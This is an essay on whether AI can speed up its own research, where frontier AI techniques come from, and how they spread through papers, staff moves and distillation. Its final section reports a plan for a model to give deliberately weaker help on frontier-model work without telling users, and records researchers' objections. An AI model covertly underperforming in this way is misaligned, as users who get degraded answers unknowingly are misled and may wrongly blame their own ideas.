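A speed-up of two is not yet self-improvement that compounds. Whether it becomes one depends largely on the returns parameter r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research input. Output here means how much research a lab's AI can do on fixed hardware, and input means all the research done so far. In symbols,

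S = R^r

with output S and total input R both set to 1 today. If r is 2, doubling the research doubles output twice, to 4. If r is 0.5, output rises only to 1.41.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that doubling output doubles the speed at which new research gets done. To double S, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of output therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and the AI does that research twice as fast. The time per doubling changes by a factor of

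2^(1/r) / 2

each time. For r = 2 this is 0.71, for r = 1 it is 1, and for r = 0.5 it is 2. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take the following numbers of months.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | About 34 months |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 months |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 31 years |

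If the value is above 1, progress accelerates until something outside the formula stops it, but if it is below 1, progress fades even though AI does all the work and never gets worse at it.

Research needs both researchers and compute for experiments, so fixed hardware makes acceleration harder than it appears in the table. If doubling the number of AI researchers on the same machines yields only 1.41 times as much research, r has to exceed 2, not 1, for progress to accelerate. A step that only people can do has a similar effect.

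Nobody knows the value of r for AI research. In a 2025 model for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. METR's finding doesn't settle the question either, because one doubling in speed isn't enough to predict how long the next will take. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details on bottlenecks, which would help most in estimating r, are redacted.

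A better architecture could affect this in two ways. The simpler is a one-time jump. Suppose r = 0.5 and a new design makes every AI researcher ten times as productive overnight. If the next doubling of output would have taken 12 months, it now takes 1.2, and the two after that take 2.4 and 4.8. After about 11 months output has grown another tenfold, and the next doubling takes 12 months again. The lab has gained a factor of 100 in under a year, but the slowdown continues from there.

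The other way is a change in r itself. If r rose from 0.5 to 2 with no immediate gain in output, the lab would notice little at first, but each doubling would then come sooner than the last. A new architecture might raise r by making more easy improvements available, or by automating a step that only people could do, as a model with better research judgment might. The successor to the transformer that Altman hopes for could be either kind, and its first benchmark results wouldn't show which.

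### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects the loop to close soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every author thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the earliest of their forecasts gave even odds of arrival before 2029. They now see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI already speeds up research at one lab, so the forecast's reliability depends on evidence of the kind METR gathered.

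Others who extrapolate from Anthropic get similar dates. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The acceleration compounds only if r is high enough. Altman's target of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 is slightly later.

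Ege Erdil, a researcher who has written widely on the economics of AI, has a very different forecast. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation is 2040. Full automation is a broader milestone than replacing AI researchers, so the two forecasts are somewhat closer than the dates suggest. Erdil argued in earlier essays that extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of compute for experiments, so progress on fixed hardware wouldn't compound even if AI did all the work.

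If the acceleration compounds, Anthropic's rate should climb well past twice its old level in 2027 while its training compute grows no faster than before. If the doubling came mostly from handing coding over to AI, as in Kwa's example, the rate should settle near twice the old level until AI takes over more of the remaining work.

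## Do the frontier labs make the discoveries?

METR's evidence of faster research comes from inside a single frontier lab. Such labs train the strongest models, but they may not have invented most of the techniques those models use. Outsiders can check where the techniques in open models came from, because the developers publish long reports that credit earlier work.

### The techniques inside two open models

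In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the reports on Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models behind each. He listed 36 pretraining techniques that the developers had used or adapted, whether or not the techniques were well known.

For each technique, Barnett added up the arithmetic operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. The transformer needed 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight processors. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention needed about 1.6 × 10²³, nearly 4,000 times as many. Nine techniques needed almost no computation. Most of these split a model across processors without changing the mathematical result, so a few training steps are enough to test them. Some of those tests still used thousands of processors.

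Among the other techniques, the number of operations used in the experiments grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold. Barnett summarizes this growth as a doubling every year. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical technique also roughly doubled each year. But the training compute of notable models grew faster, at 4.1-fold a year in the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, so the experiments behind a new technique became about thirty times smaller relative to a full training run between 2017 and 2024.

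Barnett then asked how many of the 36 techniques researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half, and so would a cap of eight Nvidia H100 processors. He concludes that such caps alone would not slow progress dramatically. His totals leave out failed experiments and later, larger tests of whether a technique works in bigger models, so finding these techniques took more compute than he counted. But researchers working under a cap would have used compute more sparingly.

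Barnett labels 29 of the techniques as coming from industry and 7 from universities. Six of the seven university techniques took fewer than 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could do in about a day and a half at full speed. Twelve techniques took more than 10²² operations. Companies produced eleven of them, and all but one of the twelve date from March 2022 or later.

"Industry" covers very different organizations, though. Barnett doesn't name them, but the main affiliation on each paper gives this breakdown:

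| Origin | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | 7 |
| Universities | 7 |
| Meta | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 5 |
| Microsoft | 3 |
| Nvidia | 3 |
| OpenAI | 1 |
| Four other companies | 4 |

Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed, together account for 8 of the 36 techniques, and Anthropic accounts for none. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Excluding the nine techniques that Meta or DeepSeek adopted from their own researchers, Google and the universities each account for seven of the remaining 27.

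### Eleven well-known techniques

Barnett's catalog covers only pretraining techniques that two developers chose. The next table lists eleven techniques that shaped language models or challenged the transformer, picked for their influence, with the closest earlier work beside each. Among them, FlashAttention computes ordinary attention with less traffic between a processor's fast and slow memory. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that grades each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. Reasoning models learn to write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

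| Technique | Published by | Date | Kind of institution | Closest earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, with few experts active | Google | January 2017 | Frontier lab | MIT and Toronto, 1991 |
| Transformer | Google | June 2017 | Frontier lab | Attention inside a recurrent network, Montreal, 2014 |
| Learning from human preferences | OpenAI and DeepMind | June 2017 | Frontier labs | Game agents trained on human feedback, Texas, 2008 |
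| Scaling laws for language models | OpenAI, with Johns Hopkins | January 2020 | Frontier lab and university | Baidu, 2017 |
| Rotary positions | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen | February 2021 | Small company | Relative position signals, Google, 2018 |
| FlashAttention | Stanford and Buffalo | May 2022 | Universities | Memory-saving methods from general computing |
| Mamba | Carnegie Mellon and Princeton | December 2023 | Universities | State-space layers, Stanford, 2021 |
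| GRPO | DeepSeek | February 2024 | Company with less compute | An OpenAI reinforcement learning method, 2017 |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek | May 2024 | Company with less compute | Shared keys and values, Google, 2019 |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI | September 2024 | Frontier lab | Training on a model's own written reasoning, Stanford and Google, 2022 |
| Muon | Keller Jordan and collaborators | Late 2024 | Independent researchers | The Shampoo optimizer, Google, 2018 |

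Frontier labs published five of the eleven techniques, building mostly on earlier work from universities. Smaller companies and independent researchers introduced rotary positions, GRPO, latent attention and Muon, which drew on earlier research at Google or OpenAI.

The dates are more suggestive. All four techniques up to 2020 came from frontier labs, but only one of the seven since then did. Either other groups have become much better at inventing, or frontier labs have stopped publishing what they invent.

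### From an idea to a standard part

Much of the disagreement about who deserves credit comes from treating three achievements as one: having an idea, showing that it works at scale, and making it a standard part of other people's models.

Mixture of experts took 26 years to get from the original idea to a demonstration of large gains. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, trace the approach to 1991 and write that nobody had yet shown massive gains from switching off most of a network. One obstacle was that each expert received too few tokens at a time to keep the chip busy. If a router sends each token to 4 of 256 experts and a processor handles 1,000 tokens at once, each expert gets only about 16 tokens. The Google team pooled the tokens from all its processors, so with 32 processors each expert would get about 500. The team's model that used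 the least computation slightly beat the best published result on a standard language test, with 6% of the computation. The approach became common in open models only after Mistral, in late 2023, and then DeepSeek released mixture-of-experts models.

Scaling laws show the same gap. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from Baidu, found that error falls as a power law as training data grows in translation, language modeling, image processing and speech recognition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) followed some trends over more than seven orders of magnitude and derived a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more text. DeepMind later showed that the rule was wrong, but it gave OpenAI a reason to spend far more on training.

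Inventing the transformer did not require a frontier lab's compute. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) estimated that training its larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, while the strongest rival combinations of models took up to 1.2 × 10²¹. Many universities could have afforded the experiment. Scaling the transformer up took far more compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, which convinced much of the field in 2020 that scaling worked, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, nearly 8,000 times as many as all the experiments in the 2017 paper.

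Smaller groups have often relied on others for the second and third steps. Jordan and his collaborators tested Muon on small models, and Moonshot AI then made it work on models with 16 billion and later a trillion weights. Google used rotary positions in a model with 540 billion weights before Meta's Llama made them the usual choice in open models. FlashAttention spread widely after PyTorch, the most popular software for training neural networks, added it.

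Studies of the published literature fit this division. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examined 25 years of AI papers and found that teams made up only of industry researchers were several times more likely to produce state-of-the-art models, while purely academic teams were several times more likely to write unconventional papers. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) examined 17,783 papers on language processing and 25,305 American patents from 2000 to 2022. It counted a document as novel if it combined methods, tools, datasets and metrics that seldom occur in similar contexts. Academic work scored higher than industry work, especially in patents.

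Novelty in this sense is a poor measure of importance. The transformer's main novelty was leaving out recurrence, which a score for unusual combinations doesn't measure. Combinations are also often unusual because they don't work.

Counting techniques has the opposite fault, because it gives a minor refinement the same weight as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains that they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to just two changes. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 352 at 2023 budgets, and DeepMind's correction of the scaling rule improved it by a further factor of 3.7. Both changes came from Google or its subsidiary. The factor of 352 is an extrapolation, but even a much smaller one would exceed the gain from any other single technique they measured.

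So the frontier labs share the first achievement with universities and smaller companies, clearly dominate the second, and share the third with whoever releases good open models and software.

### Does plentiful compute help or hinder?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that labs with the most compute also make most of the notable innovations. It concludes that a lab with a tenth of the compute would probably invent more slowly than its larger rivals, rather than keep up by inventing faster. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, partly because only large experiments show whether a technique still works in a large model.

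The richer labs also attract more talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for prices, the OpenAI and Anthropic salaries are about twice as high. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight from university into industry.

Epoch AI's three examples are scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models built on transformers, all from Google or OpenAI. Three famous cases are weak evidence, and the transformer is a problematic one because its inventors used so little compute. Epoch AI concedes in a footnote that these inventions may not have needed much compute, but considers it significant that they came from rich labs anyway. That could be because such labs hire the best people, in which case compute helps invention mainly by attracting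 them.

Scarce compute may help discovery by making people look for savings. DeepSeek's latent attention cuts the memory a model needs, and Magic reported matching a leading open model's base version with about a fiftieth of the compute. Epoch also grants that a large lab may stick to proven recipes because a failed run costs it much more. The known hybrids fit this, since they came from organizations such as Moonshot, Alibaba and IBM, and none of the three leading American labs has announced one.

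A failed run uses up a larger share of a small team's budget, so small teams have more reason to be cautious. The Marin team, with one large run to make, avoided unfamiliar parts for this reason. A richer lab's advantage also depends on how much compute it takes to judge a new design. Suppose one lab has 100 units of compute a year and another has 10. If judging a design takes a run of 2 units, the richer lab can judge 50 designs and the poorer one 5. If it takes 0.01 units, they can judge 10,000 and 1,000, more than either has good ideas for. Extra compute then helps little, and the lab with better ideas does better.

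Both situations seem common, since about half the techniques in Barnett's catalog took little compute and half took a lot. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly classes the transformer and mixture of experts as advances that depend on large compute, while rotary positions, FlashAttention and layer normalization, which keeps a network's numbers in a steady range, help even when compute is scarce. The techniques' origins mostly match this division. Google published the transformer and mixture of experts, while rotary positions came from a small company, FlashAttention from Stanford and Buffalo, and layer normalization from Toronto.

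Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can make up for missing compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and compute can replace each other. In a second model, which accounts for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, each is of limited use without the other. Data on four companies over ten years can't settle which model is right. The second seems closer to the truth for new architectures, whose advantages may not appear in small tests, while the first seems closer for techniques like rotary position embeddings.

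Concentration can also slow discovery if everyone pursues the same ideas. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 7.2 million computer science papers. It measured how unevenly attention was spread across keywords each year, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. The figure barely changed from 1990 to 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Over half of the researchers' moves between subfields were into AI. Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough draws people away from the varied work that the next one would need.

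The narrowing looks real, but its effect on future discoveries is harder to establish. Keywords in abstracts are a rough measure of ideas. The strongest claim, that ideas are already running out in the era of large language models, rests on about three years of data, which the researchers admit is too little. A field can also narrow because it has found something that works. Still, Mamba and Muon came from small groups outside the big labs, which is some reason to want many such groups.

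### What a count can't see

Barnett's catalog leaves out any technique that OpenAI or Anthropic kept secret, because Meta and DeepSeek could adopt and cite only what others had published. Barnett lists this among the method's limitations.

The gap has probably grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the developers of several of the largest systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose training code, the number of weights, dataset size or training time. The Information reported in June 2026 that frontier companies were publishing less of their research, and that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, was urging academics to publish more in response. Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside testers may publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI labs sought control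 over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

Google and OpenAI published 8 of the 36 techniques, or 22%. They may have found a larger share and left some unpublished, but nobody outside the companies knows what fraction they publish. Suppose everyone else published everything they found. If Google and OpenAI published one useful technique in three, they would have found 24 out of 52, or 46%. If they published one in five, they would have found 40 out of 68, or 59%.

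Duplicates lower the number of distinct discoveries, because several labs may find the same technique. A hidden discovery that another group has since published adds nothing to the total, although it may change who was first. The British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out the main methods of public-key cryptography by the mid-1970s and kept them secret until 1997, so the credit went to academics in the United States who found them independently. Closed labs may likewise have been first to find some techniques now credited to DeepSeek or to a university.

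Universities usually publish an idea as soon as they have it, but when a frontier lab shows that something works at scale, the public may see only a better product. The published record therefore understates the frontier labs' contribution most in work at scale, where their compute gives them the greatest advantage.

Two findings hint at how much labs leave unpublished. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds no appreciable speed-up in the public record of algorithmic optimization, though AI labs have often announced efficiency gains found with their own AI tools. METR calls the lack of a speed-up something of a puzzle. Unpublished gains would explain part of it, but so would announcements that exaggerated small gains. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that methods specific to one developer can change the compute needed for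 a given ability by a factor of up to 61, though some of that range may come from weak developers rather than strong ones with secrets.

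## How does a technique leave the lab that found it, and how fast?

A method can spread even if the lab that found it doesn't publish it. Researchers take jobs elsewhere, customers see what the product can do, and rivals learn that an approach works, which may be what they most wanted to know.

| Route | What outsiders get | What they still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | The design and the main settings | Whatever the writers left out, often including what failed |
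| Released weights and code | A model they can run, inspect and train further | Usually the training data and the earlier experiments |
| Staff who change employer | Experience of what worked and what didn't | Code and data, which should stay behind |
| A product's behavior | Clues from its speed, price and answers | The method |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | The method, if they want it |
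| News that something works | A reason to spend money on it | Everything else |

Papers differ in how much they disclose. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper described the model but not the software used to train it on a large cluster. Engineers at Nvidia filled much of that gap in 2021 with a new version of Megatron-LM, their open training software. Releasing a model's weights reveals its architecture completely, because anyone who runs the model needs to know its layers, heads and experts.

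A product can reveal something about a technique even when the company hides the details. OpenAI concealed the reasoning of its o1 model but charged customers for the hidden tokens, so customers could tell from their bills how many the model had written.

A rival can save compute just by hearing which idea worked. Suppose a lab has ten promising ideas, only one of which works, and a proper test of each takes 10 units of compute. Testing them in random order takes 55 units on average to find the right one. A rival that has heard which one worked needs only 10. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one person had done it.

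### Mixture of experts, 2017 to 2023

Google's researchers published their version of mixture of experts in January 2017, inside a recurrent network. In 2020 they used it in a translation transformer with 600 billion weights. In January 2021 they simplified it in the Switch Transformer, which sends each token to a single expert, and released the code. At the end of that year, Meta released a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion weights to researchers. Even so, most open models of the next two years kept ordinary feed-forward layers.

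Opinion changed in December 2023, when the French company Mistral released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B. It has 47 billion weights and uses 13 billion of them for each token. In Mistral's tests, it matched or beat Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on most benchmarks, with less than a fifth of the arithmetic per token. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models in 2024, Meta in April 2025 and OpenAI in August 2025. Mixtral came out six years and eleven months after the first paper, and Meta switched more than eight years after it.

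The delay more likely came from the engineering the method needs before it is useful, since secrecy can't explain it. Developers have to spread the experts over many processors and keep the router from sending every token to the same few experts. A server also has to store every weight. Mixtral's weights take up 94 GB at 2 bytes each, compared with 26 GB for an ordinary model that does the same amount of arithmetic. Few outsiders had tried a mixture of experts that was clearly worth this trouble until they could download one. Closed labs may have adopted the method sooner. Press reports in 2023 described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

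### GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, traces how similar models spread to other labs. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but published nothing about it for another year. Meta's OPT-175B, which appeared 23 months after GPT-3, was the first deliberate attempt to copy it that succeeded. Meta made the weights available to researchers who applied for them. Cottier counts a model as a copy if it has the same architecture, starts from random weights and scores within 2% of the original.

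| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including trials and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from newer processors, which were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. Better public software also made the job easier.

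Organizations faced different obstacles to matching GPT-3. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, text and processors, but it took the GPT-3 paper to convince them that larger language models would be so useful. Google, which had paid less attention to scaling than DeepMind, took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Most other organizations lacked the money. Compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 81 times. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, set out to copy GPT-3 but had to stop at a model with 20 billion weights because it couldn't get enough processors.

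Experience can replace some of the money. At the list prices of 2022, GPT-3's final run would have cost $0.82 million on rented processors working at full speed. The real cost of a project is roughly

cost = $0.82 million × K·D/U

where K is the total compute divided by the compute of the final run, D is the share of the list price that the team pays, and U is the share of the processors' top speed that it achieves. A leading lab with its own cluster might manage K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, and would pay about $1 million. A less experienced team with K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3 would pay $8.6 million for the same model.

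Cottier's best guess is that without the papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another lab would have taken six more months to reach the same point, with a range of 1 to 18 months. OpenAI held the GPT-3 paper back for about four months, and DeepMind held the Gopher paper back for about nine. He thinks both delays slowed the spread considerably.

### AlphaFold 2, 2020 to 2021

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence. It won a blind prediction contest by a wide margin at the end of November 2020. DeepMind outlined the method in a talk but did not publish a full description or code until July 2021.

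Within seven months of the first announcement, a small academic group at the University of Washington had come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI. The researchers had learned from the talk that attention could work directly on a protein's sequence and related sequences, and that the network could output the structure itself. They used those ideas to build their own network, RoseTTAFold, which was somewhat less accurate than AlphaFold 2. In 2022, another academic group released OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that others could retrain from scratch.

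The task was feasible for academics because the training data came mostly from public databases and AlphaFold 2 has fewer than 100 million weights, under a thousandth of GPT-3's 175 billion. The contest had also shown that the approach worked.

### Reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. It disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in writing, and that the model's results improved with more of this training and more time to think. It published a few complete examples of the reasoning and hid the rest.

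DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI's o1, and Alibaba and Google followed before the end of 2024. On January 20, 2025, a little over four months after o1, DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training o1 took perhaps ten times as many, though its figure for o1 is a rough guess.

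Some of this speed came from work already under way. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, seven months before o1 appeared. A four-month lag can therefore reflect quick copying, parallel discovery or both.

The recipe spread even faster once DeepSeek had explained it. Within a week, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that learned a number puzzle, using under $30 of compute. At that price, other researchers could check the central idea for themselves, though the small model didn't rival R1.

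### How distillation works

Distillation, in its original form, trains a small network on the complete list of probabilities that a larger one assigns to the next token. Suppose that after "the dog" the larger model gives "barked" 70%, "growled" 20% and "ran" 10%. If the smaller model gives these words the probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, its loss is

−(0.7 ln q₁ + 0.2 ln q₂ + 0.1 ln q₃)

which is lowest when the two lists agree. Ordinary text would have shown it only one of the three words.

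A company that pays for access to a rival's model usually gets the finished text but not the full token probabilities. The company can still train its own model on that text, as it would on text written by people. Epoch AI notes that calling this distillation is inaccurate, but the term is still widely used.

DeepSeek did this openly with its own model, R1. It trained four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's written reasoning, totaling around 4 billion tokens. Marin's pretraining used about 4,500 times as many tokens. In the table, AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each.

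| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| The same | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| The same | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| The same | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much distillation appears to transfer depends heavily on the test. The smallest distilled model scores within 14 points of R1 on MATH, and looking only at that test would suggest that almost everything had transferred. But it gets barely a third of R1's score on AIME, and on GPQA it scores only 9 points above guessing.

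Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and cuts it far more for a narrow skill. It also points out that a developer usually has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that can reason in many kinds of task. Distillation also transfers abilities without revealing how they were produced. For example, Claude's answers can teach another model to write better code, but they don't show Anthropic's attention design or its optimizer.

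### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic accused three Chinese labs in February 2026 of distilling Claude without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it described networks of resellers that replaced each blocked account with a new one.

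Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, or about 7,700 per exchange. The volumes below assume that the exchanges with the other labs were equally long.

| Lab | Exchanges | Rough number of tokens | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.2 billion | Reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
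| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 26 billion | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek's share is less than a third of the volume of R1 outputs it used to train the Qwen models, but it may be more valuable than its volume suggests. Some of the prompts asked Claude to grade answers, and a grade of a few tokens can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Others asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would produce training data for a reasoning model.

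This route can also be fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. DeepSeek had answered a similar suspicion in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but conceded that its base model had trained on web pages containing AI-written text.

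*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting another 28 million responses. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". His argument defends the technique, which Anthropic also calls legitimate, but doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

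In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI backed Anthropic in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They wrote that distillation is the core of six named companies' development strategy, and that DeepSeek had used it to train R1 and V3. The same month, Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to seven labs, including an Alibaba campaign with 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

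The claim that some distillation took place seems well supported, since a company and three agencies describe it in detail. There is much less public support for the claim that it is the core of Chinese development. Anthropic identified the labs from internet addresses, payment records and account data that outsiders can't examine, and it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which would also hold back its competitors. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation matters to China's AI sector as a whole. DeepSeek also couldn't have gotten its latent attention from distilled text, and it published the design before any leading American lab had described one like it.

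### What travels with a person

Noam Shazeer's career shows why companies pay so much for people whose best ideas are already published. Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and helped invent the transformer, the 2017 version of mixture of experts, the Switch Transformer and a way to share keys and values between attention heads. He left in 2021 after Google chose not to push a chatbot project he favored, and co-founded Character.AI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026). Google brought him back in August 2024, and he left for OpenAI in June 2026.

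In June 2024 Character.AI, Shazeer's start-up, described how it kept down the cost of serving its chatbots. All attention heads shared one set of keys and values, five out of six layers attended only to the latest 1,024 tokens, and neighboring layers shared their caches. According to the company, these changes together shrank the cache more than twentyfold. Shazeer had published the idea of shared keys and values at Google five years earlier, and Character.AI added evidence that an extreme version of it worked for millions of users.

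Google's Gemma 3, an open model from March 2025, also has five local layers for each global one, with the same window of 1,024 tokens. Gemma 2 had alternated local and global layers one for one, with a window of 4,096. It is often hard to trace what a person brings to a lab. Shazeer had returned to Google seven months before Gemma 3 came out, but Character.AI's description was public by then, so Google's engineers could have read about the design or found it themselves.

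In the 2024 deal, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and also required Shazeer to come back, which suggests that documents and code weren't enough. An experienced researcher remembers which promising ideas failed and which results from small models misled the team, and papers rarely report either. He can also judge whether a new proposal deserves a large run.

A group that leaves together takes more knowledge than one person does. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and included the lead writer of the GPT-3 paper and one of the discoverers of the scaling laws. By December 2021 their new company had published work on a model with 52 billion weights. The founders still had to raise money and write new software, but they already believed that scaling worked. Hiring doesn't consistently help those who are behind, because people also move in the other direction. Epoch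 AI gives the example of university researchers who join the richest labs.

### What has closed

Google published the transformer within months of inventing it but has since tightened its publication policy. In February 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's AI chief Jeff Dean told researchers that the company would share papers only after it had turned the work into products, the Washington Post reported. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter approval process for papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Former employees said they had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish.

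A six-month embargo is long compared with some of the lags above. If rivals need four months to catch up with a method once they know about it, the embargo more than doubles the time Google has it to itself. But the embargo does little if the product reveals the idea.

DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 but released no code and let outsiders use it only through a website with usage limits. Many scientists protested. By September a start-up, Chai Discovery, had released a model with similar accuracy, and in November DeepMind published the AlphaFold 3 code. Withholding the code delayed other users by some months, but the paper gave competitors enough detail to build a similar model.

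OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped describing their main models in any detail, so the techniques that spread through papers now come mainly from Chinese companies, universities and small groups.

An AI model that assists with research can also pass on know-how that no paper contains, such as how to keep a large training run stable. In June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model, it announced that the model would give less effective help with building frontier language models and that users would not be told (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic planned to alter the user's prompt, shift the network's internal vectors in a chosen direction, or apply a small add-on to the weights. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

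Researchers objected strongly. A user whose request Anthropic refuses can turn to another tool, but one who unknowingly gets worse answers may blame the idea being tested. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, raised a broader objection, which Willison also quotes. He argued that if Anthropic wants to slow recursive self-improvement, it should stop using its own top model for frontier research and let everybody else use it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote. Anthropic had done the opposite, which he thought both advances the frontier and concentrates power.

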